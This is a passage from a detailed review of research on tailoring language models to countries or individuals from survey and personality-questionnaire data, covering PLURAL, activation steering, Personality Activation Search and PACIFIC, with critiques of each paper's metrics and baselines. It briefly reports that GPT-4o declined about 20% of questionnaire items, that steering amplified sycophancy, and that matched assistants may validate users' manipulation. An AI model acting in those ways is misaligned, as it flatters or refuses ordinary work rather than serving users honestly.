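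PLURAL probably has around 400,000 pairs, rather than the 500,000 or so that the paper reports. That is about 200 per respondent instead of 250. With 2,000 people, 41 groups and five examples per person in each group, there can be at most 410,000 pairs. The training sets also support the lower number. After Agarwal and colleagues removed long prompts and set 5% aside for validation, the five countries they used had 17,400 to 18,884 pairs each. Adding the 5% back gives 18,300 to 19,900, just under the maximum of 20,500 per country.

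### Whether differences between people survive

Converting survey answers into preference pairs could lose the differences between countries, so Agarwal and colleagues tested whether a simple classifier could predict a respondent's country. Their sample was 500 people from India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The classifier was right 89.4% of the time when it used the original survey answers.

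For the converted data, they turned each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They subtracted the dispreferred reply's embedding from the preferred reply's and averaged the differences for each respondent. Using these averages, the classifier was right 78.0% of the time.

The subtraction removes local details that appear in both replies, but not those that appear mainly in the preferred one, such as an appeal to a Japanese idea of duty to one's parents. Since the generating models were given each respondent's country, part of the 78% may come from the models' associations with that country.

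The researchers also compared how far apart respondents within a country were before and after conversion. After they divided all distances by the average, the two distributions differed by only 0.051, or about 5% of the average distance. The conversion therefore preserved the overall amount of variety. But shuffling the converted data among the respondents in a country would give exactly the same result, so it doesn't show that two people who disagreed in the survey also ended up with different pairs.

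### Scores on the GLOBE dimensions

The main test uses GLOBE, a study that compared 62 societies on nine cultural dimensions, such as assertiveness, power distance (roughly, acceptance of hierarchy) and planning for the future. GLOBE surveyed about 17,300 middle managers, and both its questions and its respondents differ from those of the training survey. A benchmark based on GLOBE has 100 dilemmas for each dimension. For performance orientation, for example, a model might have to choose between equal bonuses and bonuses based on merit.

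GPT-5 Mini scores each reply from 1 to 7 for how strongly it favours the dimension. The error for a country is the average gap between the model's mean scores and the country's:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{d=1}^{9}\left|\hat\mu_d - \mu_d^*\right|$$

Here $\hat\mu_d$ is the model's mean score on dimension *d*, and $\mu_d^*$ is the country's score in GLOBE.

Agarwal and colleagues trained a separate adapter for Llama 3.1 8B on each of the five countries. They compared these with prompts and with other training data, including Community Alignment, a corpus of 233,319 comparisons by annotators in five countries that *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* describes. The table shows the change in error relative to the untuned model:

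| Method | Countries | Change in error |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on PLURAL | All five | −15.7% (Japan) to −27.7% (India) |
| Prompt naming the user's country | All five | −1.4% to −6.3%, not significant |
| Prompt with the country's nine GLOBE scores | All five | Inconsistent, often no improvement |
| DPO on Community Alignment | India, Brazil | Moderate improvement in India, none in Brazil |
| DPO on PersonaHub data, 5,000 pairs | India | −7.0% |
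| DPO on PLURAL, 5,000 pairs | India | −18.1% |

The 27.7% improvement is relative to the untuned model, although the paper's abstract describes it as an improvement over "strong baselines". PLURAL still did better than the alternatives, even though the Community Alignment training sets were larger, with about 54,000 pairs for India and 33,000 for Brazil. The prompt with GLOBE scores gave the model the right answers, but an 8-billion-parameter model apparently couldn't use them.

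The gains were smaller on other models. For Brazil, PLURAL reduced the error by 6.7% with Qwen2.5 7B and by 6.0% with the 14B version. Training didn't reduce general knowledge, as Llama scored 63.7% on MMLU with the Brazilian adapter, compared with 63.2% before training.

Across countries, seven of the nine dimensions improved, humane orientation got worse, and gender egalitarianism barely changed. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that safety training may explain the last result, because matching some countries would mean endorsing unequal rights for women. PLURAL does contain replies that endorse unequal rights, since the researchers deliberately left respondents' values unchanged.

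Even the best result leaves the model far from its target. The error for India fell from 1.304 to 0.943, which is still almost twice the average difference between two of the five countries (0.494).

Part of that distance may arise because national averages over many managers tend towards the middle of the scale, while a reply that takes a side scores near one end. A model could get closer to every country just by giving more balanced answers. A baseline that scores 4, the neutral point, on every dimension would show how much of the improvement balance alone could explain.

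### What 176 people thought

Agarwal and colleagues also recruited 176 people online in India, Brazil and Japan. Each saw ten dilemmas with two replies and chose the one "more typical of values commonly held" in their country. The replies came from the PLURAL model and one of two competitors. The table gives the estimated probability that an evaluator chose the PLURAL model:

| Competitor | Evaluators | India | Brazil | Japan | Overall |
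|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 104 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Community Alignment model | 72 | 0.62 | 0.52 | – | 0.57 |

The results for Brazil weren't significantly above 0.5 against either competitor, nor was the overall result against Community Alignment.

For each comparison, the researchers showed evaluators the 36 of 900 dilemmas on which the two models' automatic scores differed most. They point out that this doesn't favour either model by design, because a large gap can favour either one. But the 0.66 applies only to that 4% of dilemmas. On ordinary ones, the replies would often be hard to tell apart, and the preference would presumably be closer to 0.5.

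The question may also favor stereotypes. In their study of four Asian communities, Yao and colleagues asked participants what they valued themselves and what they thought their community valued. In nearly all cases, people simulated by language models were closer to what participants thought their community valued. If PLURAL's generating models had relied on clichés about India, Indian evaluators might well have found the results typical. Agarwal and colleagues also asked which reply matched the evaluators' own values, but left those answers out of the analysis because the sample was too small to represent the population. The sample was also skewed, since 52 of the 68 Indian evaluators were under 30 and 53 were men.

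### Respondents or the generating model

PLURAL's pairs combine respondents' answers with information about countries from language models, some of it possibly unfounded. The best evidence that the survey matters is a comparison with PersonaHub, a large collection of invented character descriptions. Agarwal and colleagues ran about 1,300 India-related characters through the same two steps. With 5,000 pairs from each source, PLURAL reduced the error more than twice as much as PersonaHub.

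However, this comparison changes several things at once. The PLURAL pairs have survey questions about values, real answers and a representative mix of Indians, while the PersonaHub pairs have none of these. The researchers also selected characters crudely, by searching for the string "india", which also occurs in "Indiana".

A better control would keep the questions and demographic profiles but replace each person's answers with those of somebody from another country. If the Indian model still moved towards India, the generating models' assumptions would be causing the shift. This is plausible because language models can infer a lot from a profile. Jiang and colleagues found that GPT-4o predicted a person's views on other questions correctly 60.3% of the time when given only the person's demographics, 60.6% when given 50 of the person's value statements instead, and 54.8% when given no information.

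The effect of adding more data also suggests that respondents aren't the only source of the gain. Going from 5,000 Indian pairs to the full 18,096 raised the improvement from 18.1% to 27.7%, which Agarwal and colleagues credit to PLURAL's scale. But both sets come from the same 100 people, and a random 5,000 pairs would already cover nearly four fifths of their answers, so the larger set mostly adds invented scenarios and training steps.

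Most of the gain isn't specific to a country either. The five tuned models differ from one another by only 0.089 on average, which is 18% of the difference between the countries themselves. If the Brazilian model is 0.089 away from the Indian model, its error against India's profile can't exceed the Indian model's 0.943 plus 0.089, or 1.032. The untuned model's error is 1.304, so at least three quarters of the improvement for India would occur without any data from Indian respondents.

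The shared part of the change could still come from people's answers, if respondents everywhere differ from Llama in the same way. It could also come from the models that generated the replies or from the instruction to take sides. The training method also matters. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred replies kept 23% of the differences between countries after one pass through the data and 30% after two.

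*Synthetic Cultural Agents from Aggregate Anchors* (Gonzalez-Bonorino, Biriukova and Capra, 2026) keeps the generating model's idea of a country out of the training data by using the same 658 scenarios, each with two replies, for all 16 countries and never naming a country in the text. The Global Preferences Survey scores countries on six preferences: trust, risk taking, patience, altruism, returning good for good, and returning harm for harm. If a country's trust score is zero or above, the more trusting reply is labelled as preferred, and if the score is negative, the other reply is. Apart from small differences in the training runs, the resulting models can differ only because of these labels.

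The researchers trained one adapter per country with DPO, then had it answer World Values Survey questions, again without naming the country. On trust, the models' ranking of the countries correlated with the original scores at 0.74, compared with −0.07 for the untuned model when the prompt named the country. All seven countries with non-negative trust scores ranked above all nine with negative ones. So survey labels can carry over to differently worded questions without help from stereotypes in the training text.

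A general tilt towards one kind of reply could produce much of this pattern, even if the models learned nothing specific about trust. The seven trusting countries also had non-negative scores on two to five of the other five preferences, compared with zero to three for the nine other countries. The United States had non-negative scores on all six preferences and Mexico had none, so their training labels were exact opposites. Results for the other preferences were weaker, with a correlation of 0.01 for returning harm for harm.

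The models also don't clearly match real people. Their trust scores correlated at 0.32 with human answers to the same questions (interval −0.22 to 0.77). The human answers correlated at only 0.39 with the Global Preferences Survey. The two surveys may not measure quite the same thing, in which case a model could learn one perfectly and still be wrong about the other.

### Survey questions as forced choices

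Jiang and colleagues used a simpler conversion that doesn't require inventing a situation. They rewrote 253 survey questions as 929 first-person statements, such as "I don't believe in life after death". These statements are enough for predicting someone's views but not for training a model to give advice.

In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) turn ten World Values Survey questions into concrete dilemmas. For instance, the question on the importance of religion becomes a choice of whether to support a company's plan to replace religious holidays with days that employees choose themselves. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the dilemmas, and the researchers selected 600 of them, split evenly between family, workplace and legal settings. Each dilemma has two options that represent opposite values.

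Unlike Agarwal and colleagues, they checked whether the same people answer both formats consistently. They gave 65 Vietnamese respondents the ten original questions and three dilemmas for each. Answers to six of the ten questions were significantly related to the dilemma choices on at least one of two tests. The correlation was strongest for the importance of God (0.65) and respect for authority (0.58). Answers about happiness, signing petitions, national pride and economic security versus self-expression were not significantly related to the dilemma choices.

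Even six may be too high. The correlation for trust is −0.30. Taken at face value, this means that people who said they trusted others chose the trusting option less often, so a preference pair built from that answer would mark the wrong option as preferred.

The researchers use the dilemmas for activation steering instead of DPO. They run the model on each situation with one option and then with the other, and average the differences in its activations:

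$$\mathbf{v} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\mathbf{a}_i^{+} - \mathbf{a}_i^{-}\right), \qquad \mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\mathbf{v}$$

Here $\mathbf{a}_i^{+}$ and $\mathbf{a}_i^{-}$ are the activations for the two options of dilemma *i*, **h** is the model's activation when it answers a new dilemma, and α sets the strength and direction of the shift. No country is mentioned in the training text. The researchers use dilemmas that aren't in the test to choose α separately for each country, so that the model comes as close as possible to that country's survey averages.

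They tried this on three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, with Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam as targets. Combining steering with a prompt describing the country's typical answers worked best, and moved the models significantly closer to the human averages in almost every case. For India, Qwen's distance fell from 3.59 to 0.63, and Llama's from 2.45 to 1.86.

The method can't easily change one value at a time. The researchers place models on a two-dimensional map, with traditional versus secular values on one axis and survival versus self-expression on the other. Steering along one axis alone also moved the models 72 to 81% as far along the other. The two axes are also correlated across countries, at 0.47. Steering somewhat reduced the models' general knowledge too. In the worst case, Gemma's score on a multilingual version of MMLU fell from 60.8% to 53.0%.

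The country descriptions appear to contain a conversion error. The prompts describe a person in Denmark as "Not very happy" and a person in Mexico as "Not at all happy", although people in both countries usually report high levels of happiness. The numbers probably ran from unhappy to happy, while the labels ran from happy to unhappy. A reversed scale is easy to miss in a table of numbers, and it would swap the preferred and dispreferred replies in every preference pair built from that question.

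### Adding narratives to survey answers

Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Surveys to Narratives*, kept the survey answers unchanged and added other texts about each culture. They started with CultureLLM's survey data, training a separate adapter for each of ten cultures, and then added either Wikipedia articles or material from NormAd, a collection of etiquette notes and short stories about everyday manners. In one story, a woman visiting a friend asks whether she should leave by a certain time, and the question is whether this is socially acceptable.

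They tested the adapters on recognizing offensive texts from each culture, and proposed a measure of "cultural distinctiveness":

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{M_{ii}}{\max_j M_{ji}}$$

Here *n* is the number of cultures, and $M_{ji}$ is the score of culture *j*'s adapter on texts from culture *i*. *D* is 1 if every culture's own adapter does best on that culture's texts.

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
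|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Survey and Wikipedia | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Survey and NormAd | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| All three | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

Adding NormAd improved distinctiveness for all three models, though the gain was small for two of them. Adding Wikipedia lowered it for Gemma and Qwen, and using all three sources lowered it further. The claim by Adilazuarda and colleagues that narratives "consistently" improve distinctiveness is therefore true only of NormAd.

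*D* also probably doesn't measure distinctiveness. Ten identical adapters would do equally well on every culture and get a perfect score of 1. Llama scored low with survey data largely because the Spanish adapter did best on eight of the ten cultures. That probably had more to do with how well each adapter followed the test's instructions than with culture.

The accuracy results on the offensive texts are similar. Adding NormAd to the survey data raised Llama's average F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, from 29.6 to 40.9. It made little difference for Gemma and Qwen, which both did slightly better with no cultural training. The narratives may help a model that struggles with the task, but there is little evidence here that they make survey answers more useful in general.

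### One answer turned into a pair

The following pair is an invented example. Suppose Ana, the respondent from the earlier examples, strongly agrees that adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents. This statement easily passes the prescriptive filter.

| Part of the pair | Text |
|---|---|
| Request | Since her fall, my mother can't manage alone. I could move back to my home town and look after her, but I'd have to give up a job I love. My brother has found a good care home. What should I do? |
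| Preferred reply | Move back. You can find another job, but your mother needs you now, and looking after her is part of being her daughter. Ask your brother to share the costs and take over at weekends. |
| Dispreferred reply | Choose the care home. She'll have trained staff day and night, and you'll keep the work that makes you happy. Visit often, and make your time together about more than her care. |

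Ana said only that children have a duty. The fall, the job, the brother and the good care home are all invented, and so is the assumption that doing one's duty means moving in. Ana might think a dutiful daughter finds her mother a good home and visits every week, in which case the label is wrong. Showing her the two replies would settle this in about a minute, but doing so for all 200 of her pairs would take more than three hours.

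## Steering a model towards one person's questionnaire answers

Zhu and colleagues adjust a model's internal activations until it fills in a personality questionnaire much as a particular person did. They use that person's ratings without inventing scenarios or replies. Their paper, first released in 2024 and presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, treats existing personality inventories as a large store of individual preferences. They call the 325,505 completed forms in their dataset, PAPI, "preference samples", although none of the respondents had judged anything an AI wrote.

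### What the benchmark asks a model to predict

For the Big Five, a method must predict one person's answers to the 300-item form from their answers to the 120 short-form items, which are also in the longer form. For the dark traits (Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy), it must predict nine answers from the other 18, six per trait.

Zhu and colleagues leave out the 120 familiar items when they test free text. They don't mention doing so in the main test, which they describe as predicting the 300-item answers. If they scored all 300 items, a method could get 40% of them right by copying the answers to the familiar ones. The dark-trait test doesn't have this problem.

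For each inventory, Zhu and colleagues chose the 300 test respondents by sorting everyone into 300 clusters of similar answers and taking the person closest to the centre of each. This covers a wide range of personalities, but unlike a random sample, it favours people whose answers are typical of their cluster, and they are probably easier to predict. The paper's results by age, sex and country suggest this, because the method's error on every Big Five trait was higher in all six age groups, both sexes and all 18 countries than in the main results. An overall average can't be lower than the average of every group it contains, so the breakdowns must include other people who were harder to predict.

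### How Personality Activation Search works

The method, Personality Activation Search (PAS), intervenes in a model's attention heads, which are components that pass information between positions in the text. Each head outputs a vector, and Llama 3 8B has 1,024 heads.

PAS first turns the questionnaire statements into short texts. Each text asks whether the model agrees with a statement about itself and ends with "Yes" or "No". The model reads these texts, and PAS records what every head outputs. It then trains a linear probe for each head, which is a simple classifier that tries to tell the two kinds of text apart:

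$$p_\theta(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma\big(\langle \theta,\, \mathbf{x}\rangle\big)$$

Here σ is the sigmoid function, **x** is the head's output, θ is a vector of learned weights, and ⟨θ, **x**⟩ is their dot product, which is large when **x** points the same way as θ. PAS trains the probe on 60% of the recorded outputs and measures its accuracy on the other 40%. PAS then keeps the *K* heads with the most accurate probes. Results were best with 24 heads, nearly as good with 6 or 12, and worse with 48.

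For each selected head, PAS rescales θ to a standard length and uses it as the direction in which to push. While the model runs, each layer then computes

$$\mathbf{x}_{l+1} = \mathbf{x}_l + \sum_{h} Q_l^h\big(\mathrm{Att}_l^h(P_l^h \mathbf{x}_l) + \alpha\, \mathbf{v}_l^h\big)$$

where $\mathbf{x}_l$ is the activation entering layer *l*, $P_l^h$ converts it into the input of head *h*, $\mathrm{Att}_l^h$ is the head's usual computation, and $Q_l^h$ converts the result back. The only addition is $\alpha\mathbf{v}_l^h$, the steering vector times its strength, which is zero for heads that PAS didn't select.

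The last step is to choose α. PAS tries values between 0 and 10, checks how well the model's answers match the person's, and keeps narrowing the range around the best value. This works if the error has a single low point. Above 10, the model's calculations tended to overflow.

The paper does not make clear how the probe uses the person's own answers. It describes texts ending in "Yes" as positive examples and those ending in "No" as negative ones. Taken literally, this would give everyone the same direction, towards agreeing with statements in general. Presumably the positive example is the one whose ending matches the person's answer, so Ana's for "Am the life of the party" would end in "No". In the user test, however, the researchers set α based on how far each person's trait scores were from the population average, which suggests that some of the personalization comes from the strength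 rather than the direction.

### What the alignment score measures

Zhu and colleagues measure success by the average distance between the model's ratings and the person's:

$$S_d = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{1}{N_{d,i}}\sum_{k=1}^{N_{d,i}}\left|m_{ik} - p_{ik}\right|$$

Here *d* is a trait, *M* is the number of test respondents, $N_{d,i}$ is the number of test items on that trait for person *i*, and $m_{ik}$ and $p_{ik}$ are the model's and the person's ratings of item *k*. A score of 0 is a perfect match, and 4 means the model chose the opposite end of the scale from the person every time. Reverse-scoring an item doesn't change the score, because flipping both ratings leaves the distance between them unchanged.

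Suppose a model rates Ana's four extraversion items before and after steering:

| Item | Ana | Before | Distance | After | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Am the life of the party | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Don't talk a lot | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Start conversations | 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Keep in the background | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Average | | | 2.0 | | 0.5 |

A model that answered 3 to everything would score 1.0 for Ana, and one that picked options at random would average 1.5. Always answering 3 would score no worse than 2.0 for any person. Zhu and colleagues report neither baseline, so it is hard to judge whether a score of 0.9 is good.

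A slightly better baseline, which also needs no language model, is a simple regression that predicts each new answer from the person's four earlier answers on the same facet. These four-item scales had an average alpha of 0.75 in Johnson's web samples. If ratings of an item have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, the regression's average error should be roughly 0.8, compared with 0.88 for PAS on the Big Five.

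### How PAS compared with training and prompting

The table gives the sum of the scores on the Big Five, then the sum on the three dark traits. Lower is better.

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAS | 4.41 / 4.48 | 4.74 / 4.47 | – |
| Personalized Soups | 4.98 / 4.68 | 5.21 / 4.83 | – |
| Few-shot prompting | 5.96 / 5.19 | 5.21 / 4.73 | 4.42 / 2.39 |
| Prompt with a written description | 7.03 / 5.22 | 7.12 / 5.06 | 7.71 / 5.21 |
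| DPO | 7.45 / 5.52 | 7.21 / 5.09 | – |
| PPO | 7.62 / 5.65 | 7.54 / 5.38 | – |

Few-shot prompting puts the person's short-form answers in the prompt. Personalized Soups trains 19 separate models, one for each level of each trait (high and low for the Big Five, three levels for the dark traits), and averages the models' weights in proportions that depend on the person's scores. PPO is a reinforcement-learning algorithm often used in RLHF.

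PAS has the lowest totals on both Llama models. Prompting with a summary of the answers can lose information. For the written description, a language model was told to turn the 120 answers into a paragraph about the person without using words like "accurate" and "inaccurate". GPT-4o's Big Five error was 7.71 with this paragraph and 4.42 with the original answers.

DPO and PPO did so badly that something probably went wrong in training. On Llama 3 8B, their error averaged about 1.5 per Big Five trait, which is what random answering would give for Ana. PPO came last even though its reward was the negative distance between the model's rating and the person's, which is what the test measures. In DPO, each pair set the person's answer against its opposite, such as "Very Accurate" against "Very Inaccurate", and neutral answers were left out because they have no opposite. These pairs teach the model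 which side of the scale the person is on, but they don't directly train it to choose "moderately" over "very", or to choose the middle at all. The model was also trained on at most 120 items, about 33 times each.

The paper's appendix compares PAS with fairer competitors. Full fine-tuning of Llama 3 8B had a Big Five total of 4.89 and LoRA had 4.94, both worse than PAS's 4.41 but much closer to it than DPO's 7.45. As in the experiments of Nie and colleagues, the poor DPO result is stronger evidence about how the researchers built the pairs than about whether preference training can use questionnaire answers.

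### The claim to beat GPT-4o

Zhu and colleagues say that PAS on Llama 3 8B outperforms GPT-4o. They based this claim in the first version of the paper on Big Five totals of 4.41 for PAS and 4.42 for GPT-4o (lower is better), a difference of 0.002 points per trait. The conference version repeats the claim in its introduction, but its results now include the dark traits, which bring the totals to 8.89 for PAS and 6.81 for few-shot GPT-4o. GPT-4o is ahead on six of the eight traits, all except agreeableness and openness.

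This comparison has flaws in both directions. GPT-4o declined to answer about 20% of the questions, often those that touched on self-awareness, and the researchers left these out of its score. It may also have gained from copying answers in its prompt, if the Big Five test included the 120 items given there. Its error on the new items could then be as high as 1.47, compared with its overall average of 0.88. But copying can't explain GPT-4o's lead on the dark traits, where its lead is largest, because those test items are separate from the ones in the prompt.

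The lead of PAS over few-shot prompting on Big Five error shrank from 1.55 with the 8-billion-parameter model to 0.47 with the 70-billion-parameter model. The error of few-shot prompting fell from 5.96 to 5.21, while the error of PAS rose slightly. Zhu and colleagues suggest that larger models are less adaptable to an individual, but they also ran the 70B model in a compressed 4-bit form, which may have affected the result. The benefit of PAS over showing a model the answers seems greatest for weak models, and even Llama 3 70B is weak by current standards.

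PAS takes less time and memory than training, but the paper gives differing figures for the time. According to the abstract, PAS needs a fifth of the time DPO does, while the introduction puts it at a sixth of the time for DPO and PPO. In the appendix's measurements, DPO took 3.8 times as long as PAS and PPO took 4.9 times as long, so PAS needed about a quarter of DPO's time and a fifth of PPO's. DPO and PPO also used six to seven times as much memory. The paper's figure of about 1,000 stored numbers per person looks low. With 24 heads and 128 numbers per head, Llama 3 8B would need 3,072, which is still tiny. Few-shot prompting needs no fitting, but the model has to process the answers again in every conversation.

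### Effects outside the questionnaire

The researchers also tested whether steering changes what a model writes. They gave it statements that weren't among the 120, such as "Would never cheat on my taxes", and asked it to describe a situation and what it would do, think and feel. GPT-4o then judged how well the text matched the person's actual answer. On Llama 3 8B, PAS beat few-shot prompting in 31% of cases and lost in 27%, with the rest tied. Three human judges preferred PAS in 41% of cases and few-shot prompting in about 21%. Steering therefore affects free text too, although these texts are still self-descriptions on the questionnaire's own topics.

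Reasoning problems are less like the questionnaire, but Llama 3 8B still did better on all eight reasoning datasets when steered towards high conscientiousness than towards low conscientiousness. The differences were small. On GSM8K, a school maths test, accuracy was 74.2% with steering towards high conscientiousness, 72.8% with steering towards low conscientiousness, and 73.5% without steering. The difference was in the same direction on every dataset, so this is probably not just noise. But the researchers didn't try the vectors for other traits, so the effect may not be specific to conscientiousness.

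### Steering against prompting in later work

PAS selects the heads whose outputs are easiest to read, on the assumption that steering them will also change behaviour most. Later work gives reasons to doubt this, since a direction can track a trait without having much influence on it. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) collected activations from Llama 3.3 70B while it played characters with known Big Five scores. According to the summary in *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026), the resulting directions were good for detecting traits but weaker for steering.

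*Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* also cites a finding that the Big Five steering directions aren't independent, so pushing a model towards extraversion may change its agreeableness as well. This can make it harder to match a person's combination of traits, such as being outgoing and disagreeable.

Steering can still work better than prompting. The best method in *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) imitates a prompt's effect on the activations and adjusts its strength for each activation, whereas PAS uses one fixed strength. When applied at all layers, this method made all three models express the intended traits better than prompting did, while constant steering at all layers did so for two of them. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that steering amplified sycophancy and hallucination more than prompting did, but worked poorly for whole identities. One person's 120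 answers are closer to an identity than to a single habit like flattery, so the case for steering a model towards them is weaker.

### Whether people want an assistant like themselves

A model that matches Ana perfectly would be shy. She may prefer a confident assistant, especially if she wants help with a speech.

Zhu and colleagues say that an assistant aligned with its user's values is "certainly" a good assistant. Their evidence comes from three people, two computer science students and a psychologist. Each filled in the short form, and the researchers steered Llama 3 70B towards that person's answers. The three then compared the steered and unsteered models' replies to 300 general requests, without knowing which model had written which reply.

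| Assistant compared with the unsteered model | Preferred | Tied | Not preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered towards the person's answers | 38% | 31% | 31% |
| Steered towards the opposite answers | 29% | 33% | 38% |

Leaving out ties, the matching assistant won 55% of the time. This is a small advantage, and three people can't tell us much about users in general. The instructions also asked them to consider how well each reply fitted their personal values, which favours the matching assistant if they simply wanted a good answer.

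The opposite assistant is a poor control as well. Most people describe themselves as fairly kind and reliable, so reversing their answers gives a less kind and less reliable assistant, which hardly anyone would want, whatever their own personality. A better test would steer the model towards a different participant's answers. If two participants with different personalities each preferred the assistant that matched them to the one that matched the other, resemblance would be the likely reason.

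The paper's example of tailored advice has a similar problem. A user with high conscientiousness and low extraversion is nervous about a job interview. The unsteered model suggests practising with a friend. At the supposedly best steering strength, the model gives a nine-step plan in which the user rehearses alone first and then, "if comfortable", tries a mock interview with a trusted friend. The user may well prefer this plan, but an interview means talking to strangers, and somebody who finds that hard might benefit more from practising with a friend.

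### Using traits to predict preferences

An assistant can also use someone's personality without adopting it. *PACIFIC* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether knowing a user's traits helps a model predict what they would choose. Its dataset has 1,200 invented preferences, 120 for the high end and 120 for the low end of each Big Five trait, each with a question and four possible answers. In one example, a user enjoys concerts only from the standing area close to the stage, and the question is how to get tickets for a festival. The correct answer is the pass for the front of the crowd, and the alternatives include a reserved seat and a quiet VIP lounge.

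The main experiment gives the model five of the user's preferences, but not the one that determines the correct answer. These five either reflect a mixture of traits or all reflect the trait behind the correct answer. Another condition gives the model only trait labels for the preferences and the four options. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Model | No preferences | Mixed traits | Same trait | Trait labels only |
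|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 25.8% | 29.3% | 63.0% | 37.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 33.8% | 29.5% | 88.8% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.5% | 63.5% | 97.5% | 97.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.0% | 61.5% | 99.3% | 97.8% |

Preferences that share a trait are clearly more useful than a mixture, and the stronger models do almost as well with the labels alone. Both results follow largely from how the dataset was made. Gemini 2.5 Pro generated each preference from a trait, together with a correct answer meant to fit both, so a model given the trait can find the answer by matching. Real preferences also depend on money, habit, health and what one's friends are doing. GPT-4o-mini got half the questions right without any information about the user, so many of the correct answers are recognizable on their own.

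The closest thing to evidence about real people comes from 15 annotators who had taken a Big Five test. They saw questions matched to their own strongest trait and preferred the intended answer to the other three 91% of the time. Zhao and colleagues don't report whether people low in that trait would have preferred it too. If introverts also liked the front-row pass, the answer would be popular for reasons unrelated to extraversion.

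In real conversations, a user's earlier remarks reflect a mixture of traits and aren't labelled by trait. Zhao and colleagues therefore trained a search component to find past preferences that share a trait with the new question. With Gemma, this raised accuracy from 30% with ordinary search to 43%, well short of the 63% with hand-picked preferences. Gemma also tended to assume that users had the more flattering traits. When it guessed traits from stated preferences, it was right at most 40% of the time for the low end of a trait, such as low openness. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to training on human feedback, which may teach models to treat a liking for routine as a fault.

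Their scoring rules also contain a theory of what people want. For four of the traits, they assume that people like things that match their personality, so an organized person likes structured tools. For neuroticism, they assume the reverse, that anxious people want reassurance. For example, an anxious traveller chooses a three-hour layover over a 45-minute one, while a calm traveller accepts the risk of the shorter one to save time. Under this theory, PAS does the wrong thing for anxious users. If a user rates "Panic easily" as accurate, PAS pushes the model towards giving the same rating, but the user needs an assistant that stays calm and plans for delays.

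The assumption is doubtful for the other traits too. It comes from research on consumers, who may well choose products and activities that fit their self-image. But an assistant is more like a colleague. Someone who forgets appointments probably wants an assistant that remembers them, even if they also like spontaneous holidays.

### When a close match is harmful

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that resemblance can be harmful even if users like it. An assistant that thinks like its user may rarely challenge them, which the researchers consider a particular problem for people high in neuroticism or low in openness. For users high in Machiavellianism or narcissism, it might validate manipulation or self-absorption. The researchers also warn of emotional dependence, and of companies or fraudsters using detailed personality profiles to target or imitate people.

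If a respondent admits to using others for their own ends, the model gets a better alignment score by claiming to do the same. PAS matched respondents poorly on narcissism and psychopathy, with errors of 1.6 to 1.9. Safety training may have made the Llama models less likely to endorse such statements, in which case part of the error is desirable.

Zhu and colleagues propose three remedies but tested none of them. The first is to monitor conversations and weaken the steering when it seems to reinforce harmful behaviour. The second is to introduce other viewpoints, and the third is to let users choose which traits the assistant may use. The first two would require someone other than the user to decide which of the user's traits an assistant shouldn't copy.

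## Predicting a person's or group's values from a few answers

Personality Activation Search fits a model to one person using only that person's answers, 120 of them for the Big Five. Other methods first learn from many respondents how answers correlate. A new person or group then needs to answer far fewer questions, because the model can predict the remaining answers.

### Why a few answers can be enough

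Answers are correlated across people. Suppose eight people have said yes or no to four statements:

| Respondent | Religion is important in my life | Divorce is usually justified | Children should learn to obey | Most people can be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Chloe | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dev | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Eva | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Farid | No | Yes | No | Yes |
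| Grace | No | Yes | No | No |
| Hugo | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ines | No | Yes | No | No |

Ana has only answered the first statement, and she said yes. Of the four other people who said yes, three reject the statement about divorce and three think children should learn to obey, so our best guess is that Ana would do both. Her answer doesn't help us guess whether she trusts people, because religious and non-religious respondents are each evenly split on that question.

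Predicting a person's values from a few answers works fairly well when the data covers thousands of respondents and hundreds of items. In the World Values Survey experiments of Jiang and colleagues, copying the answers of the most similar respondents was right about 74% of the time on broad positions, against 65.0% for always choosing the most common answer. GPT-4o got only 63.5%, slightly below that baseline, even with 200 of the person's own answers in its prompt. A much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, went from 54.3% to 74.7% after training on other respondents' answers. GPT-4o apparently lacked data on which answers tend to occur together.

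### Group Preference Optimization

*Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) uses the same idea to predict the answers of whole groups. It treats each answer option as a response and the share of the group that chose it as its preference score. If 45% of a group chose an option, that option gets a score of 0.45. A language model turns each question and option into an embedding, and a separate transformer learns to predict the scores.

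To train this transformer, the researchers repeatedly pick a group and divide its questions at random into context and targets. The transformer sees the scores for the context items and has to predict the hidden scores for the target items. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{g,m}\Big[\sum_{i=m+1}^{n}\log p_\theta\big(y_i^g \mid x_{1:m},\, y_{1:m}^g,\, x_i\big)\Big]$$

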